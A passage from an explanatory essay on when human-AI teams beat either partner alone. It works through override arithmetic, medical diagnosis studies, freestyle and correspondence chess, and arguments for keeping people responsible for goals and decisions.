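| **AI right** | 63% | 27% |
| **AI wrong** | 7% | 3% |

Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would be right in every case except the 3% where both are wrong, so the pair can reach at most 97%. The person can rescue the AI in 7% of cases, but could spoil a right answer in 27%. Let *r* be the share of possible rescues in which the person overrules the AI, and *w* the share of the AI's right answers that the person overrules when the two disagree. The pair's accuracy is then

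$$0.90 + 0.07\,r - 0.27\,w$$

If the person overrules the AI in 80% of the cases where only the person is right, but also in 30% of the cases where only the AI is right, accuracy falls to 87.5%. If that 30% drops to 15%, accuracy rises to about 91.6%. Overruling improves accuracy only if the person is more than about 3.9 times (27/7) as likely to do it when right as when wrong.

The required ratio equals the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. Here the AI's odds are 9 to 1 and the person's are 7 to 3, so the ratio is 9 ÷ (7/3), again about 3.9. If the AI improves to 99%, its odds become 99 to 1 and the required ratio rises to about 42. The person is as accurate as before, but can now correct the AI in only 0.7% of cases and could replace its right answer with a wrong one in almost 30%. Better AI therefore makes this kind of synergy harder unless people also get better at recognising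 its mistakes.

If the person tends to make the same mistakes as the AI, they can correct fewer of its errors. If they are wrong every time the AI is wrong, no way of choosing between their answers can exceed the AI's own accuracy of 90%.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how strongly the partners' errors can correlate before synergy becomes impossible. For accuracies of 90% and 70%, the formula sets the limit at 1.43, but the correlation cannot exceed about 0.51. At that maximum, the weaker partner makes every error the stronger one makes. The formula therefore allows synergy in a case where it is impossible. Guo and colleagues say in a footnote that the formula is exact only for partners who do little better than guessing, so it is no guide to most real systems. Their results also do not cover discussions in which the partners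 come up with a new answer.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a simpler and more useful result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the AI is the better partner, and the final answer never departs from one that both agree on, the pair does better than either alone exactly when right overrides of the AI outnumber wrong ones. This is the same condition as in the example, stated as a count of cases.

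### Seven medical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their result to seven studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Two studies used real AI tools, and the other five used simulated ones.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | Simulated |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | Simulated |
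| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Simulated |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | Simulated |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | Simulated |
| Lesions in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | Real |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | Real |

AI helped the doctors in all seven studies. But doctors and AI together did better than either alone only in the three studies where the doctors were better than the AI. This is the same pattern as in the 2024 meta-analysis.

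The ECG study shows what went wrong in the other four. In 83 readings, only the doctor was right at first, and the doctors kept their answer in 71. In another 173, only the AI was right, and the doctors kept their wrong answer in 102. They were therefore about 1.5 times as likely to overrule the AI when they were right as when they were wrong. With these numbers of cases, that ratio had to be above about 2.1 for the doctors and the AI together to beat the AI alone. The doctors usually rejected the AI's wrong answers but kept too many of their own, so the problem was not that they trusted the AI too much.

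Of the seven studies, the one on lesions in the large bowel is the best evidence for synergy, because it used a real tool and a large number of cases. Twenty-one specialists each judged 504 video clips, and after seeing the AI's answers they gave 359 more correct diagnoses than before, out of about 10,600.

Some of this gain may have come from doctors reconsidering the case. In 245 readings, the doctor's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong but the doctor's final answer was right, while in 173 both were right and the doctor changed to a wrong answer. These changes account for a net 72 of the 359 extra correct diagnoses, and following the AI's answer cannot explain them. A comparison group of doctors who took a second look without AI would show how much of the remaining gain came from the AI.

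The spinal study had a much larger gain, but it involved only seven doctors and 12 X-ray images. In the studies with simulated tools, someone had to decide which of the AI's answers would be wrong, and those mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than a real system's.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working in teams. In freestyle chess, players may use any help, including engines (chess programs), databases and other people. One of the best-known series of freestyle tournaments began in 2005. On 15 June, before the semi-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

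According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two amateurs from New England, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament using three ordinary computers and four engines. They beat a team led by a grandmaster in the final and finished ahead of Hydra, a powerful chess machine. Some of the grandmasters in the tournament had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Without computers, a player at that disadvantage would expect to score about 0.3% of the available points.

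The amateurs seem to have succeeded because of how they used the engines, since they could hardly have corrected a grandmaster's strategy by themselves. Stephen's profile in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton's own account, lists a master's degree in statistics but no chess title. Still, one tournament is limited evidence. Nobody tested how the engines would have done without the amateurs, and some observers suspected that a strong grandmaster was secretly helping them, which the rules would have allowed.

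Two years later, computers playing alone were serious rivals to human-computer teams. A 32-processor computer playing by itself came first among 112 participants in the main event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). The top ten then played a final, which a human-computer team won. The computer came sixth (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

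The most systematic comparison is *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which uses a stronger engine from 2013 to grade games from 2005 to 2008. It compares 850 performances by freestyle entrants with about as many by computers alone. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 highest rates of agreement with the stronger engine's moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. Whether the teams showed synergy therefore depends on the measure, even in their most successful years. The comparison is also imperfect because some freestyle entrants were machines playing alone.

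Human help remained valuable for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that this line led to a drawn endgame and chose a move that led to a winning endgame instead. The win was too many moves away for the engines to find. This is the kind of rescue that the override arithmetic requires, made by a person who knew where the engines were unreliable.

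Engines with neural networks then removed most of these opportunities. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He reports that strong correspondence tournaments now regularly end without a win. He thinks people's main remaining chance may lie in very long plans. In one game of the final, he saw a way to make progress, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves.

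If all the players have excellent engines, a small human contribution may no longer be enough to win, so a tournament full of draws does not prove that people add nothing. But engines now leave very little for a person to correct. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that in 2025 an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, by 14–2 in fast games that it started without one of its knights.

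In chess, people and machines together did better than either alone only temporarily, if at all. People could make up for the machines' weaknesses for a while, but the machines improved faster than people learned to spot their remaining mistakes. People can still learn from engines, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did. But that experiment counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so it could not have shown the grandmasters doing better than AlphaZero.

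Other fields may develop differently from chess. A chess engine has the full board position, so a human partner has no information to add, but a doctor working with an AI system can get more information by asking the patient a question.

### Reasons to keep people involved

Synergy measures performance on a task someone has already chosen. Even in the experiments that tested an AI alone, researchers picked the task, decided what counted as a right answer and scored the results. The AI worked without help only on the individual cases. These experiments therefore cannot measure how much people contribute by setting the goals, which Licklider listed first among the human contributions.

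King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, updates Licklider's division of labour. King built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. Licklider had left forming hypotheses to people, but King says machines can now do it. He thinks people are still better at physical and social understanding, at taking moral responsibility, and at finding questions that are important and not just answerable. Even if machines became better at predicting which questions would lead to discoveries, people would still have a reason to choose the goals, since they have to live with the results.

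A separate reason is that patients may want a doctor who can explain a decision and answer for it, and the law may require one. Where full automation is not an option, the alternative to a doctor with AI is a doctor without it, so augmentation is the more relevant measure, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that synergy should not be the only standard, even for accuracy. Two very poor partners can achieve it and still be wrong most of the time. A pair can also be more accurate overall but less accurate for one group of patients, or gain a little accuracy while doing much more work. And because researchers can measure synergy only once they know the right answers, a doctor cannot use that measurement alone to decide whether to trust the AI about the next patient. Ferrario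 and colleagues would treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as whether the pair stays accurate after the AI changes.

Margondai and colleagues recommend that people move from doing the task to specifying it, checking the results and overseeing the system, though they find little sign of this shift in labour-market data. The override problem also applies to checking, because a person who cannot recognise the AI's mistakes adds little by approving its answers, even if they are formally responsible for them.

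Keeping a person in charge can therefore make results worse, and testing the human, the AI and the pair gives an estimate of how much. In the ECG study, doctors who used the simulated AI and had the final say were about four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, but about seven points more accurate than doctors without it. A hospital with a real system and similar results would have to decide whether having a doctor responsible for the diagnosis is worth losing four points of accuracy, or whether its doctors could learn to overrule the AI more selectively.
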